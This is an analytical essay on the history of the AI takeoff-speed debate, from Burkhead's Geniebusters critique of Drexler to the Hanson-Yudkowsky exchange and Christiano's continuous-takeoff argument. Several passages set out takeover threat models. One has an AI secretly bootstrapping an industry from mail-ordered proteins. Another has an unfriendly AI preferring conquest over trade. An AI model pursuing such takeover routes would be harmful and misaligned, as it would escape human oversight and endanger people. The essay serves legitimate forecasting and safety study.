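# Lyle Burkhead's Geniebusters and the Later Debate over AI Takeoff Speed

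## Burkhead's case against a sudden nanotechnology breakthrough, 1986–1999

Geniebusters was a website of the late 1990s on which Lyle Burkhead argued that nanotechnology would not arrive in one sudden leap. Its main essay, "Nanotechnology without Genies", ran to 28 sections. Burkhead was arguing against *Engines of Creation*, the 1986 book in which Eric Drexler, a researcher at MIT, described machines that would build things atom by atom. Burkhead held that a machine able to make anything at all would amount to an industrial economy, and that anything intelligent enough to run such a machine would want payment. The site's central passages survive in posts he sent in April 1999 to the Extropians mailing list, a discussion list for enthusiasts of radical technology, where he quoted them for his critics. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* names Drexler, the economist Robin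 Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky among the list's members.

The argument bears on AI because Burkhead considered the atoms "a red herring" (Burkhead 1999, *Re: Geniebusters*, 13 April). In his view, Drexler's prospect was dizzying because it had machines with human intelligence doing all the design work for free. People who study AI now debate a similar prospect, which they call takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Takeoff speed is how long that period lasts. In a local takeoff, nicknamed FOOM, one project improves itself so fast that it outgrows the rest of the world. In a continuous takeoff, there is no sudden jump because slightly weaker systems come first and already change the world, though the whole process can still be fast. Most fast scenarios rely on an intelligence explosion, which the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The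 Singularity*, defines as a rapid increase to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one.

### Drexler's assemblers and the genie machine

Drexler's basic device was the assembler, a molecular machine that builds things, including copies of itself, by placing atoms or molecules. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes the 1986 version as a factory smaller than a living cell. Conveyor belts carry parts from one nanomachine to the next, and arms on the outside build replicas. An advanced assembler of a million atoms might have ten thousand moving parts. Since the device copies itself, people would only have to build the first one themselves.

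Self-copying alone would not make the breakthrough sudden, and Drexler added two more ingredients. First, engineers could design ahead, using computers to work out what assemblers should build long before any assembler existed, so that finished designs would be waiting for the first working machine. Second, AI would take over design and management. On page 81 of *Engines*, in a passage Burkhead copied out, Drexler imagines AI systems with great technical ability and enough social ability to understand human speech and wishes. Such a system, if put in charge of energy, materials and assemblers, might deserve the name "genie machine": "What you ask for, it will produce." The home-computing magazine COMPUTE! soon brought the idea to a wider public. Its *Editor's Notes* (1987) placed the Breakthrough 20 years away, give or take a decade or two.

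Burkhead used the name "Assembler Breakthrough" for a scenario in which somebody designs a universal assembler in advance and sets it going, and it comes into existence "with explosive force". His main objection was economic, while other critics had challenged the chemistry, as Garfinkel (1990) did in *Critique of Nanotechnology*, published in the *Whole Earth Review*.

### A machine that can make anything

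Burkhead's method, which he called calibration, was to take a proposed system, find an existing one of similar complexity, and judge the first by what people already know about the second. He cared more about the method than about his conclusions, and his post of 2 April 1999 ranks the validity of the method at the top, the truth of the conclusions below it, and his own competence at the bottom ("Maybe I'm an idiot"). Section 18 of the site has a small example, which Yudkowsky (1999) quotes in *Re: Geniebusters*. Burkhead asks when a program will be able to do a coder's job, and he wants any answer to begin with whether that program would be more complex than Windows 2000, less complex, or about the same.

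Burkhead compares the assembler to the economy. The Breakthrough requires a system that can make anything, including copies of itself, and the economy already makes whatever people tell it to make. He argues that a nanosystem with the same range will "amount to the same thing as an industrial economy", and that using smaller parts does not make the job simpler.

Billy Brown, apparently a programmer, engaged with this argument more closely than any other critic. Brown (1999), in *Geniebusters (was: RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again))*, agreed with what he took to be the major thesis, that inventing nanotechnology would not by itself bring genie machines and the end of economics. But he thought the comparison with a modern industrial nation was too crude to predict anything. Ten days later, on 9 April, he argued that an industrial economy spends most of its effort coping with the physical world and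 needs a separate kind of plant for each kind of good. A general-purpose fabricator working in a sealed chamber, he thought, would be about as complex as one automated factory, with humans still supervising it. Software resembling a compiler could turn a high-level design into instructions for filling a volume of space with atoms. He concluded that the system needed to make "anything" would be comparable to a rather small nation, or perhaps a large city, rather than a large nation.

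Burkhead replied on 10 April by asking where the sealed chamber comes from. Another factory makes it, he argued, and that factory's machines and computers also come from somewhere. A contractor put up the building with machines of his own, and tracing all these sources leads back to the whole ecology of factories. He also suggested imagining a program that simulates the compiler, putting simulated atoms into place on a screen, and asking how complex it would have to be. The real system would be at least as complex. He wrote that the difficulty of a design problem depends on the complexity of the task rather than the size of the parts.

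In his post of 11 April, Burkhead conceded a good deal, writing of Brown's city, "I don't necessarily disagree with this". He added that if "anything" means a pre-defined set of products of moderate size, a fully automated system like a programmable machine tool would be enough, without a city. In his view, only a box that can make "literally anything" has to be a society.

This concession seems to weaken his case more than he noticed. The regress of factories is a decent reply to the sealed chamber, since somebody has to build the chamber. But if a city's worth of equipment could produce most of what an economy produces, a fast and very disruptive change might not need the universal box. Burkhead responded by asking the other side for a structured proof that the Breakthrough could happen with a less general system.

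It is also doubtful that Drexler ever promised the universal box. As Freitas and Merkle point out, "universal assembler" occurs in *Engines* only in a section heading, and on page 246 Drexler states plainly that assemblers will not be able to build everything that could exist. He made the same point decades later in a conversation summarised by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2015). Still, the assemblers on page 81 are "able to make whatever they are told to make, without need for human labor", which a reader could fairly take literally.

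Robert Bradbury criticized the comparison on different grounds in November 1999, when the site came up on the list again. In *Re: No Singularity?*, Bradbury (1999) wrote that microelectronics depends on other technologies, namely machining, grinding, purification and crystal growth, whereas nanotechnology could build the factories that build more nanotechnology. Only biotechnology, he wrote, does anything similar. If he is right, calibrating against ordinary industry leaves out the property that might make growth sudden. But Burkhead's question about the sealed chamber applies here too, because a device that copies itself on a lab bench is still a long way from one that can also supply its own chamber, power and feedstock.

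### Program it or pay it

If a nanosystem is as complex as an economy, something has to run it. Drexler proposed that AI would do this, and Burkhead argues against that proposal with a story about a pipeline.

Burkhead imagines that he wants to run a pipeline from his back yard to the Saudi Arabian oil field and pump the oil out. One person can't do that, so he imagines having the Exxon Corporation at his command. He gives the chief executive a specification and orders the company to plan the work that afternoon and finish within five years. The chief executive agrees. The executives retool their divisions, retrain staff and hire subcontractors, who drop their other work, and the pipeline is finished on schedule. Burkhead asks whether anything in this seems implausible.

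Burkhead next imagines a mite-sized Exxon, staffed by mite-sized humans or by mite-sized robots with human intelligence, one for each employee of the real company and its subcontractors. They have equivalent tools, computers and consultants, and the same corporate organisation. He gives the tiny chief executive the same order in the same peremptory tone. He asks why this Exxon would obey him when the actual one wouldn't, and whether it would help if the staff were smaller still, the size of nanobots.

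From this he draws a distinction between a genie machine, which makes whatever its owner tells it to make, and a Genie, his term for an entity with at least human intelligence and sensorimotor ability that works for free. The genie machine depends on the Genie, because something has to turn a vague wish into a finished design and then manage the building of it. Burkhead says Genies cannot exist. If people have to program robots to build a skyscraper, the programming is a labour cost. If the robots need no programming, they are making the decisions that an architect and a contractor make, and people will have to deal with them as they would with a contractor, which means paying them. He wrote that this "is a logical point, not a technical point".

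Brown had objected that nobody had shown that software capable of replacing a human would demand a salary. Burkhead replied on 2 April that he meant only software that makes unsupervised decisions requiring human judgment. Many employees, he said, are automatons for all practical purposes, and machines can and do replace them. He expected automation to keep growing inside a larger realm that isn't automated. He also included an exception in brackets, saying that agents will want wages "unless you can find some other way to motivate them".

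That bracket matters a lot. The Exxon story does show that size is irrelevant, and anyone who found Drexler's helpers plausible just because they were tiny should find it embarrassing. It doesn't show that intelligence brings a wish for wages. The mite-sized workers want what human workers want because Burkhead built them as copies of human workers. Yudkowsky saw this at once. In a reply that Lorrey (1999), in *Re: Geniebusters*, reproduces, he wrote that human selfishness is "quite independent of our intelligence" and that what an AI wants is a technical question about its goal system. Mike Lorrey added that people ask for pay because of how human motives evolved, and that an AI has no children to house. A designer who can choose what an AI wants has found Burkhead's "other way to motivate" it, and then the logical point has turned into an engineering problem. (A hard one, perhaps. Yudkowsky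 agreed that beyond a certain level nobody can give AIs orders, but he put this down to technical reasons.)

Peter McCluskey's objection is more damaging, because it works even if Burkhead is right about motives. In *Re: Geniebusters*, McCluskey (1999) recalled that ten years earlier he would not have believed that search engines, mailing lists or his favourite operating system would ever be free. He argued that, on Drexler's assumptions, somebody will probably build an AI and release it as open source once there is enough processing power. Copying it would cost almost nothing. If supply and demand set the price of intelligence, that price would then fall to roughly the cost of the processor, memory and disk that a copy runs on, even if every agent insisted on payment.

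Others on the list had come close to this point. Darin Sunley, in a post dated 1998 in its header but archived with the 1999 thread, complained that Burkhead treated cost, intelligence and complexity as one quantity. He noted that his own 450-megahertz computer had cost about $900, while his father's 20-megahertz machine from the late 1980s had cost about $2,000. He added that software workers are neither rare nor expensive once the first one exists. Lorrey measured an AI's cost of living in electricity and worn-out hardware.

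Copying also weakens the other half of the dilemma. Burkhead was right that programming the robots costs something, but it only has to be done once. If programming costs D and the robots build n identical skyscrapers, it adds D/n to the price of each. Yudkowsky remarked that ten million skyscrapers would be as easy, or as hard, to build as one. He said that by Burkhead's reasoning, nobody could have a web browser on their desk, since it took a whole company to write it. Copying could make buildings much cheaper, but it wouldn't achieve Drexler's free design, because each new design would still cost something.

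The Breakthrough requires only labour cheap and plentiful enough to change how fast things get built, so Burkhead could not have answered McCluskey just by saying that cheap labour isn't free. He had already protested, in a post of 8 April 1999, that he never claimed AI could not bring dramatic cost savings. No reply to McCluskey is known, and Burkhead's last known post in the thread dates from 15 April, four days before McCluskey wrote.

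### How fast, then?

Burkhead thought nanotechnology would develop gradually because there are no Genies. Without them, he argued, every step requires "an effort of concentration in a human mind", so nanotechnology will grow out of existing technology over decades. A stronger version on the home page, which Burkhead quoted in a post of 13 April 1999, says that nanotechnology "will progress at the same rate as technology in general".

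Burkhead expected atom-level control, exotic new materials, probably a new and cheaper source of energy, and cell repair machines, which would themselves be highly modified cells. He accepted that AI might exist, but thought a human-level AI would not work for free and so would leave the economic framework as it was. He gave this explanation in April for the home-page thesis, quoted by Bradbury, that "Artificial intelligence is irrelevant". In his post of 15 April, he accepts the word "static" for his view only in the sense that change will always happen "within an unchanging framework". In the same post, he forecasts one of the greatest extinctions in the planet's history, with few human survivors, and an end to the need to die for people who last another 20 or 30 years in the right company.

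An unchanging framework does not determine how fast an economy grows. If Burkhead is right about the economy-sized complexity and the paid agents, the result is an economy in which some of the workers are artificial. Whether it grows at the old rate depends on how fast those workers think and how quickly their numbers rise, and calibration against a human economy assumes human rates for both. Yudkowsky made this point in the reply that Lorrey reproduces. He suggested that even fairly simple uses of assemblers, such as vastly more powerful computers, or $3 trillion of venture capital entering the field, could compress decades into months. He had gone further on 8 April, arguing that an AI would be native to code in a way no human is, so even a limited "coder drone" might outprogram the whole human race, and might then enhance itself rapidly. He thought that asking about human-equivalent coding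 ability, as section 19 of the site does, missed the point.

That is already an argument about AI takeoff, and Burkhead responded to the idea briefly. Yudkowsky's website described runaway positive feedback giving rise to something transhuman. In *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Burkhead (1999) agreed "in general" but wrote that the process need not be runaway and "will proceed at its own pace, whatever that is", which is barely a forecast of takeoff speed. He also preferred to think of feedback in his own mind and body, not in a computer.

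Anders Sandberg, another member of the list, used Burkhead's method better here than Burkhead did. In a passage that Burkhead quoted on 29 March 1999, Sandberg complained that talk about superintelligence lacked calibration. He wrote that technology does not necessarily jump, that economics is always involved, and that if somebody has a technology, many others probably have it or are close to it. He thought of writing a Geniebusters for uploading, the copying of human minds into computers. His point about rivals bears directly on whether one project could outgrow the world, while Burkhead's two arguments, about complexity and wages, address that question only indirectly.

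### The straw man and the missing number

Yudkowsky's broadest complaint was that the whole site attacked a position nobody serious still held. In a post of 12 April 1999, he called it a straw-man argument and referred Burkhead to *Nanosystems*, Drexler's later technical book, and to his own *Coding a Transhuman AI*. Burkhead replied the next day by quoting Drexler's introduction to the web edition of *Engines*, then only a couple of years old. Drexler had written that there was "not much I'd change in *Engines* if rewritten today" and that the basic concepts had survived critical examination. Burkhead also noted, correctly, that Yudkowsky had admitted to skimming two chapters of the site.

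Burkhead's reply answers the straw-man charge as far as the popular book is concerned, since Drexler plainly still stood by it. The reply is weaker on the technical case, and it quotes nothing from *Nanosystems*. Drexler said in the Open Philanthropy conversation that *Nanosystems* argued more conservatively, for manufacturing systems with a smaller range of inputs and applications. *You have been 'grey gooed'*, a Times Higher Education retrospective apparently by Drexler, says that the field turned away from small self-replicating machines more than a decade before the article was written.

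By November Yudkowsky had sharpened his objection. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: No Singularity?*, argued that if Burkhead defines cost as atoms plus intelligent labour and treats both as fixed, the cost of dinner can never change. What matters is whether a person can eat beef Wellington every night for almost no effort, and with AI labour perhaps they can. This seems right about the "logical point", which Burkhead could protect from evidence only by making it imply very little about living standards. Smith (1999), in *Re: No Singularity?*, was friendlier that month, calling the essay well-reasoned and comparing Drexler's promise to nuclear power "too cheap to meter", where the fuel was cheap but the trained staff and layers of safeguards were not. The comparison is a strong example of calibration because it uses a real technology with a known outcome, and it supports the modest claim that costs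 enthusiasts leave out tend to appear later.

The physicist Mark Gubrud reviewed the site in comments published by the Foresight Institute, which had a stake in the matter because Drexler co-founded it. The review appears to date from around March 2001, judging by neighbouring items on the institute's news pages. In *Drexler Debunked?*, Gubrud also reported that other pages of the site contained Holocaust denial, admiration for Nazi Germany and white-power racism. Burkhead had defended Holocaust denial on the Extropians list too, in *creedal minimalism vs Skeptic magazine* (1996). Clark answered him in *The Holocaust* (1996) with the evidence for the gas chambers, including the testimony of the commandant of Auschwitz.

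Gubrud criticized the argument itself because Burkhead "never calculates a number". He found some interesting points on the site, but he thought it only appealed to common sense about whether such a future sounded plausible, without engaging with the calculations in *Nanosystems*. The exchange with Brown supports his criticism. Within two weeks the system under discussion had been a large nation, a small nation, a city and a programmable machine tool, and neither man had a measure of complexity that could decide between them.

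## From Burkhead to Hanson and the debate with Yudkowsky, 1999–2008

Robin Hanson made a similar argument later in 1999, and he did put numbers on it. On 9 September, about five months after the Geniebusters thread, he sent the Extropians list a short post, *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson, 1999), pointing out that many dreams of the future tend to assume autarky, or economic self-sufficiency. His first example is "genie nanotech", small plants that take in a few standard molecules and make most of what people want, including more genie plants. Another is a "local singularity", roughly what people now call a local takeoff.

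### Contact between the two men

At the end of a longer version of the essay, dated September 2001, Hanson thanks ten people, including Burkhead, for comments. He names them in roughly alphabetical order and doesn't say what each contributed. The ten also include McCluskey, Burkhead's critic from April. Hanson thanked nobody in the original post, and on 17 September 1999 he told the list that he had worked some of its feedback into the essay. So Burkhead probably commented on an argument Hanson had already written down. The word "genie" doesn't show whether Hanson drew on Burkhead, because both men could have taken it from page 81 of *Engines*.

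By November Hanson certainly knew what Burkhead was attacking. Brown had dismissed Geniebusters as an argument against a "nano-Santa Claus viewpoint" that few on the list held, and Hal Finney had answered that many people there, including Yudkowsky, did expect a much faster transformation. Hanson agreed with Finney in a post on 16 November. He thought most readers naturally got the Santa Claus view from *Engines*, and that Drexler had not disavowed it explicitly enough in print, which made it "fair game for Lyle to critique". But he also agreed with Brown that few smart people who took nanotechnology seriously thought that way. Hanson was endorsing Burkhead's choice of target, but the post doesn't show what he thought of Burkhead's reasoning.

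The two had been posting in the same threads for years. On 21 September 1996 Burkhead (1996), in *The Singularity and Nanotechnology*, was already comparing a genie machine to a large industrial economy, with a hundred million jobs to do. The next day another member, Dan Clemmensen, got a reply from Hanson to his view that anybody with nanotechnology could drop out of the global economy and live lavishly. Hanson wrote that such a life "may be very poor compared to not dropping out", which became the central idea of *Dreams of Autarky* three years later. Burkhead posted his own trade argument a week after Hanson's reply, so on the dates alone he could as easily have got it from Hanson as Hanson from him. Most likely neither needed the other, since the gains from trade are a basic idea in economics.

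Hanson's doubts about speed are older still. *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts* lists a 1994 exchange with Drexler, in the magazine *Extropy*, in which Hanson doubted that a nanotechnology transition would be as sudden as Drexler feared. Hanson (1998) gave a general reason for such doubts in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, without mentioning Burkhead. He argued that to make the whole economy grow explosively, a technology must greatly raise the return on the worst project that anybody still funds.

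The model behind this is small enough to show. Let *s* be the share of the world's capital that goes into making more capital, *i* the share of a project's return that the investor keeps, *p* the rate at which people discount the future (about 3% a year) and *n* population growth (about 1.4%). With ordinary risk aversion, people will save the share *s* only if the worst funded project has a total return of

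A = (p − n) / (i − s).

Hanson sets *i* at 50%, somewhat arbitrarily by his own account, and estimates *s* at 34% for 1995, which makes A about 10% a year. If *s* rose to 49%, A would have to be 160%. Explosive growth therefore needs a technology that improves almost every kind of investment at once, and bottlenecks make that difficult. Even if electricity cost almost nothing to produce, Hanson noted, consumers would still pay for transporting it, which accounts for most of the price. By that September, Hanson was using the list to press Yudkowsky for his best argument for explosive growth. So he had his own reasons to doubt a sudden nanotechnology boom before the Geniebusters thread.

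### A box with an economy inside, and a box that trades

Burkhead called his trade argument the Gradient Theorem. In *SCI and ECON Nanotech*, Burkhead (1996) supposes that everybody owns a genie machine, much as every feudal baron owned an estate that made its own food, clothes and tools. The machines use energy, take time, cost something to retool, and need some skill and effort from the user. Effort matters most. If word processors take more work to specify than chairs do, and some people are better at specifying them, those people will make word processors and buy chairs from others. Each purchase rewards further specialisation, so self-sufficiency is unstable. Later the same day, when pressed on transport, Burkhead granted that shipping has to cost less than the trade saves. He promised Clemmensen that even with superintelligence and self-copying software, "you will still be in an economy".

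Perhaps so, but a word processor is an awkward example for him. If people trade designs over a network and make the goods at home, trade survives but most factories close.

The main argument on Geniebusters, that a machine able to make anything amounts to an economy, concerns what the machine must contain, while Hanson's concerns how it would fare against rivals. He writes that small isolated systems keep getting more capable, but so do small systems that trade, and the traders stay far ahead. Either claim could be true without the other. If somebody one day packed a whole industrial city into a shipping container, Burkhead would be right about the machine's complexity, though it would no longer be an obstacle, and Hanson would still expect the container to lose to one that bought its chips from outside. Or the machine might be fairly simple, as Brown thought, in which case Burkhead would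 be wrong but Hanson could still be right that it would lose to rivals that trade.

Hanson grants that autarky is physically possible and asks only whether its benefits outweigh its costs. His comparison works when both sides have the same technology, but a project in a local takeoff has technology that nobody else has. It also needn't cut itself off, since it can buy from everyone and decline to share. Hanson says such a project would need an area of technology where a small group can keep making advances at will, without help from advances elsewhere, and where those advances are enough to take over the world. In 1999 he thought no such area had yet appeared.

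In much of the essay, Hanson also tries to explain why futurists hold their views rather than refute those views. He suggests that they imagine self-sufficient machines and colonies because human minds evolved in self-sufficient tribes. He may be right, but that wouldn't show that the futurists are wrong. In a reply to David Blenkinsop, Hanson said he found a takeover by a small lab hard to take seriously, and that his question was why other people's intuitions differed so dramatically.

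### Five per cent of GDP

In the longer version of the essay, Hanson put manufacturing at about 15% of GDP and the physical capital for it, meaning plant and machines, at about 5%. Control over individual atoms would directly make only the plant and machines very cheap, so it could save at most about 5% of GDP. Genie factories could save more because they would also run themselves, handling quality control, waste management and error recovery. They would make all of manufacturing cheap except raw materials and basic product design. Hanson thought this would take AI far more advanced than any that existed, and that even then the saving could not exceed 15%.

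If a share *f* of all costs vanishes and nothing else changes, the same resources buy 1/(1 − *f*) times as much. For a 5% share, that is about 1.05 times as much, or roughly one year of growth in an economy that doubles every 15 years. For 15%, it is about 1.18 times as much, or three and a half years of growth.

This is a much better argument than an appeal to the complexity of economies, and it probably disposes of the idea that cheap factories alone would end scarcity. But it covers only the goods that people buy now. Computers took a negligible share of spending in 1950, and nobody could have predicted their later importance from that share. In *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, Hanson later allowed for new products such as tiny medical implants. He also allowed that a plant that could copy itself in much less than a year might give its first owner a "large and sudden, and hence destabilizing,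 cost advantage". The size of that advantage would depend partly on what production cost just before. That condition turned out to be close to Yudkowsky's own view of nanotechnology.

### Swallowing the supply chain

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question in blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and some of the comments. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools until it can suddenly expand and dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could be used this way. Engelbart's team showed the public its first computer mouse in 1968, along with hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and displaced nobody. Hanson thought this happened because good tools need thousands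 of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

On 27 November Hanson reposted selections from *Dreams of Autarky* and wrote that their relevance to the discussion "should be obvious". The selections leave out the GDP figures and the thanks to Burkhead.

Yudkowsky's "Total Nano Domination" comes just before the repost in the book and contains his main answer to it. He argued that Engelbart had to buy chips from Intel and power from the electric company, and could not improve either. A project's gains compound only through what it does for itself. Nanotechnology differs from car manufacturing because a molecular factory that can build solar cells has its own energy, and the atoms around it are perfectly machined spare parts. As a technology absorbs more of its supply chain, each improvement contributes more to the next, and the technology depends less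 on the world economy.

Yudkowsky is saying that *f* in the formula above isn't fixed. Hanson measured it for the factories of his day, and Yudkowsky was asking what happens as it approaches one. At 5%, a technology can do little by itself to cut total costs. At 90% it can cut them tenfold, at 99% a hundredfold, and at 100% the limit disappears.

The same sum shows why Yudkowsky accepted that nanotechnology might arrive gradually. He wrote that self-replication comes in degrees. A device might make 25%, 50%, 90% or 99% of itself and still need one last expensive computer chip. If 25 countries are racing, then by the time one has machines that copy themselves from whatever is lying around, many others have machines that copy themselves from prepared feedstock, and they all still have their nuclear missiles. The leader's costs are already low just before the final step, so that step gives less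 of an advantage than it seems to.

His main reason, though, was that even a country that could build anything would need working designs for weapons or surveillance systems. Yudkowsky thought *Nanosystems* was suitably conservative except on debugging, where Drexler assumes that a broken part fails visibly, immediately and without side effects. He noted that people control every bit in a computer, yet it still takes millions of programmers to make the bits do what people want. Burkhead had made a very similar argument in 1999, that every step would need a human mind's concentration. The resemblance is striking, given how little Yudkowsky thought of the site, but nothing suggests that he got the point from there.

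Yudkowsky did not think the world would then be safe. He imagined a world where full nanotechnology already exists and one team gets working human minds running on computers a day before anyone else. Running at ten thousand times human speed, those minds would have about a year to work on their own upgrades in every hour that passed. He didn't believe in this particular future, but used it to illustrate a general claim, "As systems get more self-swallowing, they cascade harder", from which he concluded that races between them become less stable.

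### Why AI might have cliffs

Two days after the repost, Hanson warned against treating new technologies as total wars, since people who expect a war can bring one about. Yudkowsky replied in the comments by describing three kinds of technological landscape. On a smooth one, nobody can take everything, even if the competitors share nothing. On a steep one, the leader will pull away by compound interest if the competitors keep their technology to themselves, but not if they share it. The third has upward cliffs, or progress that is hard to share. On that one, whoever makes the next discovery can take over the world, even if the competitors shared everything until then. Yudkowsky said that only the steep landscape allows self-fulfilling prophecies. He thought that nanotechnology was probably on the steep landscape and that AI was among the cliffs.

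He had several reasons for putting AI there. A self-improving AI would be working on the same intelligence that does the improving. In "Hard Takeoff", he compares this to investing. A constant effort adds a constant amount each year, so *y* = *m* · *t*, while reinvested returns give d*y*/d*t* = *m* · *y*, so *y* grows exponentially. The feedback is even stronger when an AI rewrites its own thinking, and he expected such a process either to fizzle out or to explode, with little room in between.

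Yudkowsky also pointed to hardware. Chips ran at about two billion cycles a second, while neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second, so the world might already have far more computing power than anyone knew how to use for thinking. If so, the first good AI design could jump ahead, then jump again by renting or stealing more machines. He also expected AI to depend more on single insights, which would leave larger gaps between projects, and he thought AIs would find it hard to trade improvements because their designs had so little in common.

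None of this establishes a speed. The bond example shows that feedback gives exponential growth, but *m* determines whether the doubling takes a week or a century. Hanson had made the same point to Clemmensen in 1996, writing that feedback implies "only change at some speed". The barriers to trade are the more original point, since Hanson's case against autarky depends on trade being possible and worthwhile. Yudkowsky also objected that even if the AIs traded with each other and took off together, they might do so without any regard for humans. The gains from trade show that trading beats isolation, but not that it beats conquest. For an unfriendly AI with a decisive lead, Yudkowsky gave illustrative payoffs of 10 for trade and 1,000 for conquest.

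Hanson was not persuaded and replied that anything can look winner-take-all if people expect others to treat it that way, and that claiming AI is more winner-take-all than every earlier technology requires "a damn good additional argument". He thought a case based on the shape of the landscape might be possible, but he had not seen one. In 1999 he had expected software to become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone built a single program that could pass a Turing test, but that did not happen.

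### Automation without local production

In the comments under the repost, Yudkowsky and Hanson agreed on more than the debate's reputation suggests. Yudkowsky expected automation in nanotechnology to increase step by step, as it had in DNA sequencing, with a few operators looking after larger and larger systems. Hanson accepted this but said it didn't address whether production would be local. Even with full automation, different groups might each automate one stage and ship parts to each other, in which case no single project would have taken over the whole production chain.

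Yudkowsky pointed out that the typical computer did its own work on general-purpose processors, even though sending information costs almost nothing and special-purpose chips are faster. This was a reasonable observation in 2008, but Hanson noted within a week that computing was becoming less local, and that trend has continued.

In "Whither Manufacturing?", on 2 December, Hanson explained why big plants often outcompete small ones. When a plant processes bulk materials, its throughput grows with volume, while the cost of its machinery grows with surface area. Machinery cost therefore rises as roughly the two-thirds power of output, so a plant with eight times the output costs about four times as much to equip, or half as much per unit. But goods from distant plants cost more to deliver, and local plants can offer more variety. Hanson thought nobody could tell in advance which advantages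 would prove larger.

This mattered to the takeover scenario because, as Hanson told Yudkowsky, less local manufacturing makes it harder for an AI to build what it needs undetected. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could order a few proteins by mail and start building with ribosomes, the cell's molecular factories. Hanson replied that this assumed an extraordinary intelligence, a week-old AI that could turn a few proteins into an industry stronger than the rest of the world. They seem to have disagreed mainly about whether a mind that capable could appear in a week, because if it could, the economics of shipping would hardly matter.

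Hanson later became less skeptical of local production. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, a response to Drexler's book *Radical Abundance*, he accepted that mature nanotechnology would probably shorten supply chains and allow factories not much bigger than their products. But he still found no argument that it would arrive suddenly. He wrote that jet planes can circle the world quickly, but that this hardly meant the first nation with any industry could take over the world.

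### Hanson's own fast forecast

Hanson was not a gradualist like Burkhead, although *Dreams of Autarky* alone might give that impression. A year before that essay, he wrote a paper that described economic history as a series of growth modes, each much faster than the one before. According to the abstract reproduced on *The Economics of Science Fiction*, the next mode might begin within about 50 years, with the economy doubling every one month to four years. When he revised the paper, he said in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Hanson 2000) that it basically predicted a "singularity" in the next century.

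Hanson made the argument for general readers in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, which Econlib (2008) excerpted that June. The farming economy doubled about every 900 years, about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy doubled about 60 times as fast as the farming economy. After another jump of that size, he wrote, the world economy would double in "somewhere from a week to a month". That range looks like a slip, because dividing the industrial economy's doubling time of 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months. If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would start doubling annually within three years of a noticeable break from the trend.

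Radical nanotechnology could not cause this because, as he had argued in 1999, it cheapens too small a part of the economy. Machine intelligence could, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. In the terms used above, *f* is large from the start. The first machine with human abilities might cost billions of dollars and the millionth copy only thousands, and factories could produce machine workers far faster than parents and schools can raise and train human ones. Hanson stressed that this did not require machines smarter than people.

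Here Hanson disagrees with Burkhead, who had called AI "irrelevant". Hanson's robots live in an economy much like the one Burkhead said nobody could escape. Some pay rent and face eviction if they fall behind, while others might be legal slaves. His growth forecast holds whether intelligent machines are slaves or insist on wages. In the terms of the later debate, he expected a fast but non-local takeoff.

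The forecast somewhat weakens Hanson's case against autarky. He says that very fast growth would discourage slow long-distance transport and encourage local production. If capital doubles every month, a cargo that spends a month at sea must double in value just to break even. Designs and software could still cross the world in a second. The trade that Hanson counted on to hold back a local takeoff would therefore consist mostly of information, which a leading project can withhold.

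## Christiano's case for continuous takeoff and Drexler's later view of AI, 2018–2022

Hanson's case against a local takeoff depended on trade between projects. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, made a case for gradual change that requires only rivals who each want to profit first. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argued that before anybody builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a merely very powerful one that will already have transformed the world.

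### How fast is "slow"?

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The four years must end before the one year begins. Otherwise, as one reader pointed out, any growing economy would meet the condition, because a year in which output doubles always lies inside a four-year stretch in which it at least doubles. Christiano also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

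An economy that doubles every *T* years grows by 2^(1/*T*) − 1 a year, which gives these rates:

| Output doubles in | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The top row roughly describes the world so far. Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) puts growth since 1900 at about 3% a year. Suppose each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The eight-, four-, two- and one-year doublings then take 15 years in all and multiply output by 16, while 15 years at 3% would multiply it by about 1.6. Only two years separate the end of the four-year doubling from the start of the one-year doubling. Christiano similarly thought the gap between AI that produces, say, 50% growth and AI that produces 100% growth would probably be years, rather than months or decades.

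So "slow" is a misleading word for this, and "continuous" is better. The blog post *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. While criticising Christiano's argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo similarly observed that Christiano's continuous takeoff is much faster than any mainstream view.

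Christiano also forecast much faster change than Burkhead, who expected nanotechnology to keep pace with technology in general. Even in the slow part of Christiano's forecast, the general rate itself rises about sixfold, from 3% to 19%.

### Worse versions come first

Christiano's basic argument was that a somewhat worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somewhat worse AI will come first. He expected people to build and use it because its effect would be almost as large. For example, if somebody can raise a sum *X* to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising *X*/2 to train one that could merely transform it, because the owner would get six months of absurd profits. He thought technological history mostly supported this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

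The first premise is close to a truism, and nearly all the dispute is about the second. Christiano considers the reasons why a slightly worse AI might be nearly useless, and finds the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the strongest. A chimp's brain is only about three times smaller than a human's, yet chimps have no science and very little technology. If AI went from chimp to human in one step, there would be no useful intermediate stage. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimps for science or technology, so simple changes that would have helped with both went unused. AI developers, he argues, will select for usefulness throughout and make such changes as soon as they can. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's account of the debate, compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products for years before opening a sales department,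 so that its sales leap only because it had neglected something so basic.

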